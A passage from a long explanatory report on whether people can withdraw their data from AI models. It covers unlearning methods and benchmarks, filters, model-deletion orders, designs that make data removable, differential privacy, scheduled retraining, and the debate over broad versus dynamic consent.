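4. When Ruth withdraws, the developer finds the shard and slice that contain her record and deletes it. It returns that shard's model to the last checkpoint from before her slice and retrains from there.

The other 19 models stay as they are, because Ruth's record never influenced them. For one deletion, the shards reduce the retraining to a twentieth. Slices save less, because a random deletion requires on average at least two-thirds of the shard's original training, however many slices there are. If her record is in the last slice, the developer repeats only the final step, but that step is the longest because it covers the whole shard.

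The savings shrink quickly as more people withdraw. With S shards, a randomly placed deletion misses a particular shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and K deletions all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

With 20 shards, this gives:

| Deletions | Shards to retrain | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
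| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99.4% |

One person's withdrawal can require as much retraining as withdrawals by many people. If Ruth wrote 20 posts and the developer assigned them to shards at random, removing them would mean retraining about 13 of the 20 models. If the developer instead put everything by one author in the same shard, it would have to retrain only one model. But it would need to know who wrote each document, and for scraped pages it often doesn't.

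Mass withdrawals would eliminate the advantage of sharding. Nearly 1.3 million people in England opted out of sharing their health data in June 2021, and that many random deletions would almost certainly affect every shard, even with the data split into 10,000 shards.

The developer can reduce the retraining by processing withdrawal requests in batches. If 100 people withdrew one after another and it handled each request immediately, it would retrain a shard 100 times, as much work as five full training runs. Handling all 100 together would take slightly less than one full run, but the first person to ask would have to wait until the others had asked too.

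In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs, according to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022). The formula predicts that shards alone would make it about 3 and 1.7 times as fast, so the slices probably account for most of the remaining speedup.

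Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion, but gives each model less training data. In the original experiments, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points with more than 20 shards, even on simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. The loss was greater on complex tasks. A chatbot made of 20 language models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, would also be expensive to run, because every answer would require all 20.

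### How well unlearning works on language models

Researchers have therefore tried to remove data from trained language models directly. Some methods run training in reverse on the unwanted text to make the model less likely to produce it. Others train the model to prefer a different answer or a refusal. A third group changes the signals that the text produces inside the model.

Two widely used benchmarks test these methods. TOFU consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so no model could have learned about them in earlier training. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, try to remove what it learned about some of them, and compare the result with a model never trained on those authors. MUSE uses news articles and books. It tests whether a model still reproduces the removed text or its facts, whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data,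 and whether the model keeps its other abilities.

The results were poor when the benchmarks appeared in 2024. *FAME* (2025), which introduces a multilingual benchmark, reports that no method tested on TOFU deleted the data completely without harming the model. On MUSE, most methods removed only part of the memorised material and significantly damaged the rest.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, later compared eight methods on TOFU and found that the best came close to retraining in some respects. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and these rows show the range:

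| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Other abilities | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO (best overall) | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

The target for forgetting is the retrained model's score of 0.31, because a model can guess some answers without having trained on them. The privacy score measures how hard it is to tell from the model's behaviour that the removed data was once in its training set. SimNPO matched retraining on forgetting and other abilities, but did much worse on privacy. GradDiff removed too much. If a model gives plausible answers about most people but nonsense about Ruth, an observer can infer that someone deleted her data.

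Newer and stricter tests are less encouraging. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on invented personal details, such as dates of birth, and applied 20 published methods to each. They ran each model as an agent that could reason in steps and use tools, and counted a leak if a detail appeared anywhere in its reasoning, tool use, answer or summary.

None of the methods demonstrably removed the data, and a different method did best on each model. In 32 of the 60 combinations, the agent no longer worked reliably, although in two of these it was already unreliable and the method made it only slightly worse. The best method on a Llama model stopped the agent from revealing the details even when Yu and colleagues reworded their questions. But it did so by training the model to refuse, and they could not confirm that the data was gone.

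Multiple-choice questions showed that a model can refuse to give a detail it still retains. Yu and colleagues applied five common methods to the Llama model and asked it to pick the correct detail from four options. With the three methods that left its general abilities intact, including one that trained it to reply "I don't know", it still chose correctly 95% to 98% of the time. A model trained without the data was right only 11% of the time. On a Mistral model, one of the same methods reduced correct choices to 40%, but the agent then broke down in 55% of its runs.

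These models are small, with seven to nine billion weights, and Yu and colleagues gave every method the same number of training rounds instead of tuning each one. They also added the personal details by fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. If Ruth's post were one of billions of pretraining documents, it might leave a fainter trace, but that trace could also be harder to find and remove. The results are still strong evidence that a developer should not tell Ruth her data is gone just because the chatbot no longer repeats it.

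Unlearning may also leave traces of the deleted data in a model. When Dorna and colleagues retrained unlearned models on that data, many learned it faster than a model that had never trained on it.

Compression can have a similar effect. Developers often store weights less precisely so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, and the rounding can undo the small changes that unlearning made. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that models generally retained more of the removed data when each weight took up four bits instead of eight. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), compression raised one method's score for remembering facts from deleted news articles by 9.4 points, to 28.8, but lowered its score for deleted books by 5.4 points, to 25.5. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) presents a method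 that consistently reduces the return of deleted data. But anyone who downloads open weights can compress or retrain them, and the developer can't test every version.

### How a deletion can expose someone else

Even perfect retraining can harm the privacy of people who stay. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the median, the middle value in a list. Suppose five members of a patients' group rate their pain at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and the group publishes only the median, 5. The member who answered 9 asks the group to delete her score. With four scores left, the group publishes the lower of the two middle ones, 4. She now knows that another member answered 4, although that member didn't ask for any change.

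Publishing an exact median reveals someone's score even without deletions, so we may learn little from this example about the effect of deletions. Cohen and colleagues therefore constructed a task that software can perform with strong privacy protection if nobody deletes anything. They proved that if the software recalculates the result perfectly after each deletion, someone who controls a few of the records can delete them one by one and reconstruct almost the whole dataset from the results. The proof concerns this specially designed task, not a language model, but it shows that making a model match one retrained without the deleted data does not guarantee privacy.

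The person who leaves is also at risk, because the deletion can reveal their data. If the group published a total that fell from 27 to 18 after one deletion, anyone who saw both totals could work out that the missing score was 9. He et al. warn that someone with access to a model before and after retraining may be able to infer the deleted data in the same way.

Cohen and colleagues propose a new standard to protect people who do not withdraw. Under it, someone who sees the original result and then requests deletions should learn nothing more about those people than the original result and the deleted records revealed. Releasing fewer updates, each covering many withdrawals, would probably reduce the risk too, because there would be fewer versions to compare.

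### How could Ruth check?

Ruth has little chance of confirming a deletion by asking the chatbot about herself. A refusal looks the same whether the developer has removed her data or only blocked the chatbot from revealing it. Inspecting the model's weights might not confirm the deletion either. Wang, Wu and colleagues explain in *zkUnlearner* (2025) that different records can change a model in almost the same way. A dishonest developer could therefore keep using Ruth's data and produce a model that looked as if it had been trained without her data.

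One proposal is for the developer to prove that it followed the right procedure. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint, for its dataset and its model. After a withdrawal, it retrains without the person's data and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals neither the data nor the model but shows that the calculation was done correctly. The developer must choose the records for each training step at random, in a way outsiders can verify, so that it can't select convenient substitutes. The proposal also includes a check for near-duplicates that could preserve the deleted record's influence.

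This would be much better evidence than the developer's word, but the developer would have to retrain the model, which unlearning is meant to avoid, and then generate the proof. The proof would also cover only the dataset that the developer had committed to, so the developer could still have another copy of Ruth's conversations.

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes a kind of evidence that takes fewer resources to produce. For each passage, the developer measures how much less likely the unlearned model is to produce it than the original model was. The difference should be large for deleted passages and close to zero for the rest.

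They tested whether each of 11 methods provided this evidence, whether it hid from outsiders that a deletion had taken place, how much it removed and how well it kept the model's other abilities. No method passed all four tests. Three failed only because they damaged those abilities.

Tiwary and colleagues then added training to widen the difference where it was too small, and they also added a check on every answer. With these additions, all 11 methods matched a retrained model on evidence and on hiding deletions. Other abilities improved for nine of the methods but still fell short of the retrained model's.

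A good score on this measure doesn't prove that Ruth's data has gone, because the developer calculates it with models she can't inspect and the extra training directly optimises it. The original model, which was trained on her conversations, would also stay in daily use. It would draft the finished system's answers, and a filter would reject drafts that resemble the deleted data.

### Filtering the answers

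A filter blocks personal data on its way into or out of the model without changing the model's weights. An output filter checks each answer against a list of names, facts or passages and removes any matches. An input filter detects a question about a listed person and changes or blocks it before the model processes it. Both are much cheaper than retraining, and a developer can update them the day a request arrives.

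The team behind Apertus, a Swiss model, chose an output filter to handle requests to delete personal data. Because anyone can download the model's weights, the team can't apply the filter to every copy. The model's page advised users to download the latest filter every six months, but when the model first came out in September 2025, no filter was available yet. A public filter, like a public suppression list, could also reveal who had asked for removal.

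In *K-Bench*, an input filter did better than any of the 20 unlearning methods on two of the three models. It replaced the names of listed people with meaningless signals, and the agent then revealed almost none of their details. But Yu and colleagues told the filter exactly which questions concerned these people. A real filter would have to identify those questions itself, and it might miss one about "Ruthie P", the name on Ruth's blog, or block questions about other people called Ruth Palmer.

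A filter can also fail because it doesn't cover every place where the data appears. An AI agent may find Ruth's details in a database or in its instructions, even if they are not in its weights. When Yu and colleagues put personal details in these places, agents running on Llama revealed them in 22% to 86% of queries, while tests of the weights found nothing. In one experiment, a filter on the agent's reasoning cut leaks in the final answer from 83% to 46% of queries, but the total leak rate stayed at 86% because the records the agent had looked up still contained the details.

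For a hosted chatbot, a good filter may prevent most of the practical harm, and the EDPB accepts filtering as an immediate measure for sensitive data in its draft guidelines on scraping. But Ruth's data may still be in the weights, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can also require a company to delete a whole model. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The commission alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos too. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected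 from children without their parents' permission.

These orders give companies a strong reason to get permission before training, but they are much less useful to someone who changes her mind later. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful, so a regulator might have no violation to punish. The regulator would also have to consider whether deleting the model was proportionate. Deletion is easier to justify for a facial recognition tool built on misused photos than for a chatbot that has millions of users and has memorised one person's address. An order also can't recall model weights that have already been published.

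### What a developer can promise

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that people can consent to AI training at a particular moment but can't meaningfully withdraw in the same way, because their data continues to influence the model. They suggest that some effects may survive even retraining. This is too pessimistic if the developer starts from random weights and uses a corpus without the person's data. But they are right to be cautious if the developer builds the new model from the old weights or trains it on text the old model generated.

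A developer could truthfully make some promises to Ruth, under certain conditions:

| Promise | Condition |
|---|---|
| "We have deleted your data from our training files." | It can find all her records, including processed copies and backups |
| "We will not train new models on your data." | It checks every corpus against a suppression list |
| "We will try to stop our chatbot from revealing your data." | It maintains a filter and tests it regularly |
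| "This model no longer depends on your data." | It has retrained the model from scratch, or from a checkpoint saved before it used her data |
| "We have deleted every model trained on your data." | It never released the weights, and it has deleted all versions and their descendants |

Most developers of large language models could keep the first three promises for account data, such as Ruth's chatbot conversations, but they could rarely make the last two soon after a request. They could, however, tell her when they will delete her conversations, which training run will be the first to exclude them, and when they will retire the current model. Before she agrees to training, they should also tell her that withdrawing later may not change existing models.

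## Can models be built so that permission stays adjustable?

Ordinary training blends everyone's data in the same weights, so developers struggle to remove one person's data afterwards. They could make removal easier by deciding before training where each person's data will go. They could keep it outside the weights, in a store that the model searches, or put it in a separate part of the model that they can switch off. Without changing the model's structure, they could also limit how much any single record can affect the weights, or regularly replace the model with one trained on an up-to-date corpus.

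### Keeping facts in a searchable store

Many chatbots search a set of documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the developer deletes Ruth's post from those documents, the chatbot can no longer find it, but the weights may still hold what the model memorised about her in training. The deletion works fully only if the developer never trained the model on her data.

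*SILO Language Models* (2023) describes an early attempt. Its developers trained the model's weights only on permissively licensed text and put legally riskier text in a separate store. The people who produced that text could have it removed from the store. The model did poorly on subjects that the licensed text didn't cover when it used only its weights. Letting it also use the store closed much of the gap with a model trained on both kinds of text.

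Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, separated facts from the language around them. Their method has four steps:

1. Software marks the facts in the training text, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and copies them into a database.
2. During training, the model reads the whole sentence, but the software skips the date when it adjusts the weights. The model learns to look up a date at that point instead of memorising one.
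3. When the finished model needs a fact, it sends a query to the database and continues its answer from the reply.
4. To withdraw a fact, the developer deletes the entry.

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, made the store more flexible. An entry can be any short piece of text, and the model searches with its internal signals instead of a written query. They trained a model with 360 million weights and gave it a store of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia. It did far better on factual questions than an ordinary model of the same size, and lost nearly all of that advantage when they turned the store off:

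| | General trivia | Less well-known subjects | Hard factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 |
| Model with its store | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 |
| Same model, store turned off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

The model's general language skills were about as good as the ordinary model's. Feldman and colleagues also tested deletion on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. After they removed the entries, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model from one that had never learned the deleted facts, and its other abilities didn't suffer.

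However, deleting an entry doesn't always remove the answer. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, ran 12,228 deletion tests on the earlier model by Zhao and colleagues. With searching turned off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time, so the weights held very little. With searching on, it still gave the right answer in 0.7% of tests using the original database, and in 13.6% using a database that Raeesi and Roed had filled with closely related entries. For example, a model that has lost the entry for the capital of the United States may find another that gives Washington, D.C. as the seat of government. Before the deletions, the model had answered only about 33% of the questions in the 13.6% case correctly, so about two-fifths of its accuracy survived.

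If a developer deleted the entry for Ruth's diagnosis, an entry from the newspaper story about her charity walk might still reveal it. Each entry in Feldman and colleagues' store points to its source document, so the developer could easily remove everything taken from her blog. But finding what other people wrote about her would be as hard as it is in a training corpus.

The store also holds only facts, so the rest of Ruth's post, including her opinions and turns of phrase, still trains the weights. Someone who objects to any training on their writing would need SILO's stricter rule, which keeps the whole text out of training.

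A store could also offer granular choices. If each entry carried a permission code, a hospital's version of the model could search Ruth's entries while an advertiser's version skipped them. One set of weights could then serve people who set different conditions, such as Ruth, Omar and Lena. Feldman and colleagues didn't test this, and their models are tiny by current standards. A store for a larger corpus had 2.2 billion entries, which takes a lot of memory. They also haven't worked out how to adapt the store's index after a developer fine-tunes the model, as chatbot developers nearly always do.

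### FlexOlmo: a separate part for each dataset

FlexOlmo, a language model from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, stores what it learns from different datasets in different parts of the model. It uses a common design called a mixture of experts (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025, *FlexOlmo*). A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with an attention step, which relates the words in a passage to one another, and a feed-forward step, which stores much of the model's knowledge. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that chooses which of them will process each token.

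In FlexOlmo, each expert belongs to one dataset:

1. The institute trains an ordinary model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of public web text.
2. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second set of feed-forward blocks. It trains these on 50 billion tokens of its own data and freezes the blocks and attention layers of the public model, so its data can't change them.
3. The owner also trains a router vector, a list of numbers that represents what its data is about.
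4. The institute joins everyone's blocks and vectors into one model without seeing the data. For each token, the router compares the token with every vector and picks the four best-matching experts.
5. When an owner withdraws permission, the institute removes that owner's blocks and vector. The router then chooses among the remaining experts, and nobody has to retrain anything.

At each layer, the model combines the chosen experts as follows:

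output = sum of (router's weight for an expert × that expert's output)

Removing an expert removes its term from this sum. The next-best match can then replace that expert, and the router recalculates the weight of each chosen expert, but the blocks inside the remaining experts stay the same.

Shi and colleagues tested a version with eight experts. One held the public text, and the other seven stood in for private collections: news, creative writing, computer code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. These are some of the scores across 31 tasks:

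| | Average | Maths | Code | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public part alone | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| All eight parts | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

If every private owner left, the model would lose ten points on average and most of its ability in maths and code. Losing one owner would affect the model less. When Shi and colleagues switched off only the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks.

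Keeping the data separate can modestly lower a model's score. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, but took about twice as much computation to train. When trained with the same amount of computation as FlexOlmo, it scored 46.3. Running a version of FlexOlmo with three active experts took 2.5 times as much computation as running an ordinary model with 7 billion weights.

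Removal may be slightly incomplete if the institute uses an optional step. After joining the experts, it can tune the router on public text that resembles each owner's private data. A classifier trained on the private data picks this text, so the router could retain a little information about a dataset after its owner leaves. To avoid this, the institute could repeat the tuning without the text picked for that owner, or skip the step, though skipping it lowered the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

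The larger problem for Ruth is that FlexOlmo can only switch off whole datasets. Suppose her patients' forum trains an expert on posts by 100,000 members. The institute can switch off that expert the same day if the whole forum withdraws, but if only Ruth does, the forum has to retrain it without her posts. Retraining takes a twentieth as many tokens as training the public model, which is still a lot of training to remove one person's posts. *AdapterSwap* (2024) applied the same idea to adapters, which are small add-ons to a model. Retraining the one adapter that had learned from a deleted document was up to 80 times as efficient as fine-tuning on the entire dataset.

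An expert can also leak private data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 maths documents and let it try ten times to continue each one. The complete model reproduced about 70 of the documents (0.7%) almost word for word. The public model, which had never trained on the maths data, reproduced 0.1%, probably because some text is easy to predict. FlexOlmo's weights are public, so the institute can't switch off an expert in copies that other people have downloaded.

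Fine-tuning makes separation harder. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tried to extend FlexOlmo's approach to this stage and found that freezing the shared layers damaged the results. Instead, they let each expert's training change the shared layers, then averaged the resulting versions. Their model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 they got by retraining on everything together. But the shared layers had now been influenced by every dataset, so switching off an expert would no longer remove all the influence of its data. A developer that had kept the separate versions could average them again without the departing owner's version and retrain the router, but Morrison and colleagues didn't test this.

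### Smaller parts for smaller sources

FlexOlmo would become unmanageably large if every person had an expert. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) gave millions of sources their own removable parts of the model by letting those parts overlap. They trained a billion-weight model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a separate source.

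Each feed-forward layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. A random number generator uses the article's title to pick 100 sinks, and only those sinks are active when the model trains on that article. Facts that appear in many articles build up in the shared neurons. A fact found in only one article tends to settle in that article's sinks, because fewer other articles interfere with those neurons.

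To remove an article, the developer stops the model from activating that article's combination of sinks. In tests, the model then lost facts found only in that article but kept facts that also appeared in others, much like a model retrained without the article. It averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model. Removal was also hard to reverse. After Ghosal and colleagues switched off the sinks for the Harry Potter books, further training on part of the text restored no more of the books than the same training taught a model that had never seen them. With an ordinary unlearning method, further training reversed the removal within ten steps.

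A company could treat each chatbot account as a separate source, then switch off only Ruth's sinks if she withdrew. But it would have to define the sources before training, because Ghosal and colleagues have no method for requests that don't match a predefined source.

Switching off sinks leaves their weights in the model, so someone with a copy could reactivate them. The developer could permanently set those weights to zero, but other sources use the same sinks. Each removal would wipe 100 of the 8,000 sinks. Because the generator picks sinks at random, some removals would overlap, and about half the pool would be gone after 55 of them. Permanent deletion therefore suits a few exceptional cases better than a steady flow of withdrawals.

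*EMO* (2026) argues that dividing a model into parts by preset subject limits its performance, and instead lets the parts emerge from the data during training. These parts may be useful to engineers, but they needn't correspond to any person or dataset whose permission could end.

### Limiting what any record can reveal

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the outcome of training. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. The limit has the same form as the one for certified unlearning, but it compares training with a record to training without it. For any group of possible models:

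probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The same must hold if "with" and "without" are swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny extra allowance. Suppose ε is 2, which makes e^ε about 7.4. If 1% of models trained without Ruth's record would output her correct diagnosis, at most about 7.4% of models trained with it would. The real figure could be much lower.

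Developers can change the training step to limit how much any one record affects the model. The software calculates how each record would adjust the weights and shrinks any adjustment above a set size. It then adds up the adjustments from a large batch of records and mixes in random noise. The noise hides what any one record contributed, while patterns that many records share remain visible.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that its developers called the largest open-weight language model trained this way from the start. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. The guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a document or a person. A long document may fill several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times,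 with each repeat counting as a separate sequence.

The protection weakens quickly for someone who wrote more than one sequence, because ε grows in proportion to the number of sequences. If Ruth's posts fill three of them, ε rises from 2 to 6 and the multiplier from 7.4 to about 403. Multiplying 1% by 403 gives more than 100%, so in this example the guarantee no longer sets any limit. A developer could protect all of each person's data as a unit, but would have to know which data belonged to whom and would usually need to add more noise.

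Sinha and colleagues tested about a million samples of training text and detected no memorisation in a model trained with differential privacy, but some in every Gemma model trained without it. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, object that this test probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised. If they are right, the result is good evidence about typical text but much weaker evidence about text that appears many times.

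The cost in ability was large:

| | Trivia | Basic science | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | 11.2 | 51.8 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion weights) | 39.8 | 71.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) | 6.0 | 51.1 | 47.9 |

Gemma 3 was also trained with a newer method, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma with ordinary models from about five years earlier.

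Differential privacy can protect Ruth from someone learning her secrets from a model, but it gives her no say in whether the developer uses her data. The developer sets one privacy level, ε, for everyone, so Ruth can't choose a stronger one. She also can't allow medical uses and refuse advertising, and if she withdraws her consent, the model doesn't change.

If differential privacy covers everything she wrote, the model is already close to one trained without her, and her withdrawal would make almost no difference. This addresses a worry about exposure, but it doesn't help someone who objects to what the model is for. Suppose 10,000 arthritis patients don't want insurers to use a model that predicts the course of their illness. Differential privacy hides each patient's record but lets the model learn the pattern they share, which an insurer could then apply to all of them.

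### Retraining on a schedule

A developer can also keep its ordinary design and replace the model regularly. Before each training run, it uses a suppression list to remove the data of everyone who has withdrawn. It then trains a new model from random weights and later retires the old one. This removes a person's influence completely if the developer finds all their data and reuses nothing from the old model.

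How long Ruth's data stays in use depends on three periods: the interval between training runs (T), the time from fixing the corpus to releasing the model (L), and the time the old model stays available after that (R). If she withdraws just before the developer fixes the corpus, she waits L + R. If she just misses it, she waits T + L + R. With requests spread evenly over the year, the average wait is:

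T/2 + L + R

Suppose that training and testing take three months and the old model stays available for another three:

| Interval between training runs | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 7.5 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

Training a new model every three months instead of every six shortens the average wait by only six weeks, which is less than half. The developer could shorten it just as much by retiring the old model six weeks sooner. That would inconvenience businesses that had built products on the old model, but it would require no extra training.

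Training FlexOlmo's public model took 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips three days, or about 37,000 chip-hours. Computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so retraining a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 150 times as much, or 5.5 million chip-hours each time. Developers that already train new models regularly would need much less extra computation. But a new product may use old weights, so Ruth can't tell from its release date alone when her data has gone.

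### Training inside the custodian's system

Health researchers can train models where the data is kept, without handing it over. *Guidance for Informed Consent in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Research Data Alliance (RDA), an international network that promotes data sharing, calls the general approach "data visitation". An outside team sends its analysis to the host and gets back the results, while the data stays with the host.

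To train a model this way, researchers first need the usual approval for their project, and the custodian leaves out the records of anyone who has refused that kind of use. The researchers then train the model on the custodian's computers, and the custodian's staff test the weights before deciding whether to release them. If someone withdraws later, the custodian knows which models used their record and can retrain or delete any it hasn't released.

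Checking the weights is the difficult step, because nobody can read a patient's record in billions of numbers. Staff have to attack the model, for example by giving it the start of each record and seeing whether it completes the rest, as Shi and colleagues did with maths documents. Their 0.7% rate might be tolerable for maths exercises, but in a hospital dataset of 10,000 patients it would expose about 70 records. A failed attack doesn't prove the model is safe, since a better one might succeed. Training with differential privacy would add a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attack is used, if it treated each patient's whole record as one unit.

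UK LLC avoids the problem by refusing to release any model. As a compromise, a custodian could keep the weights inside and let approved users send questions to the model. Hospitals could use the model without getting a copy, and the custodian could still withdraw it. But the custodian would have to run a reliable service and watch for people trying to extract records through their questions.

RDA's guidance suggests that combining broad and dynamic consent would suit data visitation, if people get enough information to understand how their data would be used. The custodian could apply both, because it knows who each participant is and what each project is for.

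### How the designs compare

| Design | What a withdrawal achieves | How soon | Smallest unit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable store | Removes facts from answers, unless related entries supply them | At once | A fact, or a person whose entries the developer can find | No clear loss in general skills in small models; memory and search costs |
| FlexOlmo | Removes a dataset's influence, apart from possible traces in a tuned router | At once for a dataset; after retraining one part for a person | A dataset or group | 3.7 points against joint training on all the data; higher running costs |
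| Overlapping sinks | Switches off what the model learned only from that source | At once | Any source defined before training, such as an article or account | None found on general tests with a billion weights |
| Differential privacy | Nothing; the protection is the same before and after | Never | A 1,024-token sequence in VaultGemma | 11.2 against 39.8 on trivia |
| Scheduled retraining | Removes all influence if training starts from scratch | 6 to 12 months in the half-yearly example | Any record the developer can find | No built-in loss of ability; the cost of full training |
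| Custodian's system | Keeps the person out of new models; can also reach models still inside | At the next run, or when the custodian deletes a model | A person | Staff time for checks; limits on using the model elsewhere |

Scheduled retraining is the easiest to apply to today's largest models, because it needs no new design. The evidence for stores and sinks comes from very small models, and even FlexOlmo is small compared with the leading commercial systems.

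A developer could combine several designs for someone like Ruth. It could keep facts from her medical conversations in a data store, where she could delete them the same day, and use her other chats to train only a part of the model reserved for account data. It could retrain that part every few months without data from people who had left, using differential privacy to protect the remaining users.

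## Who could decide on people's behalf?

Somebody has to decide what to permit, however a developer builds its model, and so far that has been Ruth. But most people rarely use the choices they have, and some ethicists think individual choice shouldn't be the main tool even for people who do use them. They would leave most decisions to a committee. Others have proposed giving the decisions, or the work of carrying them out, to a registered company, a cooperative or software.

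### The case for letting a committee decide

Three Norwegian ethicists, Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg, published a much-cited case against dynamic consent in 2013. In The Ethics Blog (2013), Pär Segerdahl highlights two of their objections. Dynamic consent could encourage the therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that a study is meant to treat its participants. It would also make individuals responsible for the ethical review of public health research. Segerdahl adds that participants would have to judge new projects for the rest of their lives, while researchers could come and go.

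Asking participants to decide on every project themselves could take a lot of time. Suppose a biobank has half a million participants and approves 200 projects a year. If every participant spent two minutes on each project, they would together spend about 3.3 million hours a year. A committee of ten that discussed each project for two hours would spend 4,000 hours a year.

Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, argue that leaving a decision to others can itself be an autonomous choice. Someone who asks a friend to order for them in a restaurant keeps control over the choice if they know how the friend will choose, even if they don't know what is on the menu. Similarly, participants can give valid broad consent if they understand who will decide, by what values and for what purpose.

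Sheehan and colleagues then ask why participants should have the authority to shape their part in the research. They compare three situations. Airline passengers choose whether to fly, but can't change the destination once the plane is taxiing. Overseas volunteers join a programme that its organisers designed, and the people it helps would suffer if volunteers kept changing their minds. Customers in a sandwich shop choose every filling, because they are the authority on what they want to eat. Sheehan and colleagues think research is most like the volunteer programme, and that researchers and a governance body should therefore design the choices. Participants would accept or refuse the whole arrangement, with a right to withdraw on terms set in advance.

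The comparison with flying is weaker than it looks, because passengers know where the plane is going, while UK Biobank's volunteers could hardly have known that insurers would use their data. Sheehan and colleagues would let the governance body ask participants again in special circumstances, such as a change in who can get access, but the body would decide which circumstances qualified.

Mikkelsen and colleagues defend broad consent only in a stronger form. They set three tests for any consent model:

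- People learn about the relevant risks and benefits before they join.
- They can judge whether the research fits their values.
- They stay protected, and can reconsider, for as long as they take part.

Broad consent does well on the first test. The main risk to participants is that their information leaks, and this depends more on how the biobank is run than on any one study. To pass the other two, Mikkelsen and colleagues would make consent "deep" by adding two duties. Reviewers would check separately whether each project falls within the scope participants agreed to. The biobank would also report to participants regularly, perhaps once a year, and their consent would be valid only as long as the reports continued. Mikkelsen and colleagues admit that a clearly defined scope would block some useful research, and that reviewers would still sometimes approve a project a participant would have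 refused.

They also doubt that more detailed choices would prevent this, because a ticked box doesn't record the reason behind it. In their example, a woman agrees to cancer research on the assumption that it won't involve cloning human tissue. If cloning later becomes important to that research, the biobank will probably use her samples for it, because it doesn't know about her assumption.

Bruns and Winkler, who criticise study-by-study consent, question whether every choice deserves respect. They imagine a donor, Melvin, who accepts one study and rejects another because of an unconscious bias against the woman leading it. The example is less convincing than it seems, because broad consent also lets Melvin withdraw completely for a bad reason. They argue more persuasively that individual choices do little for shared aims. Someone who wants medicine to correct its traditional bias towards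 men's health will barely help by deciding where their own data goes, because that aim concerns research as a whole.

### The reply from dynamic consent's supporters

Steinsbekk and colleagues predicted that dynamic consent would require participants to renew their consent constantly, often for trivial reasons. Teare and colleagues reply that this prediction rests on a misunderstanding of how flexible the approach is. They also report that most participants in RUDY, a British study of rare diseases that uses dynamic consent, have not updated their choices. This should reassure researchers who fear constantly changing datasets.

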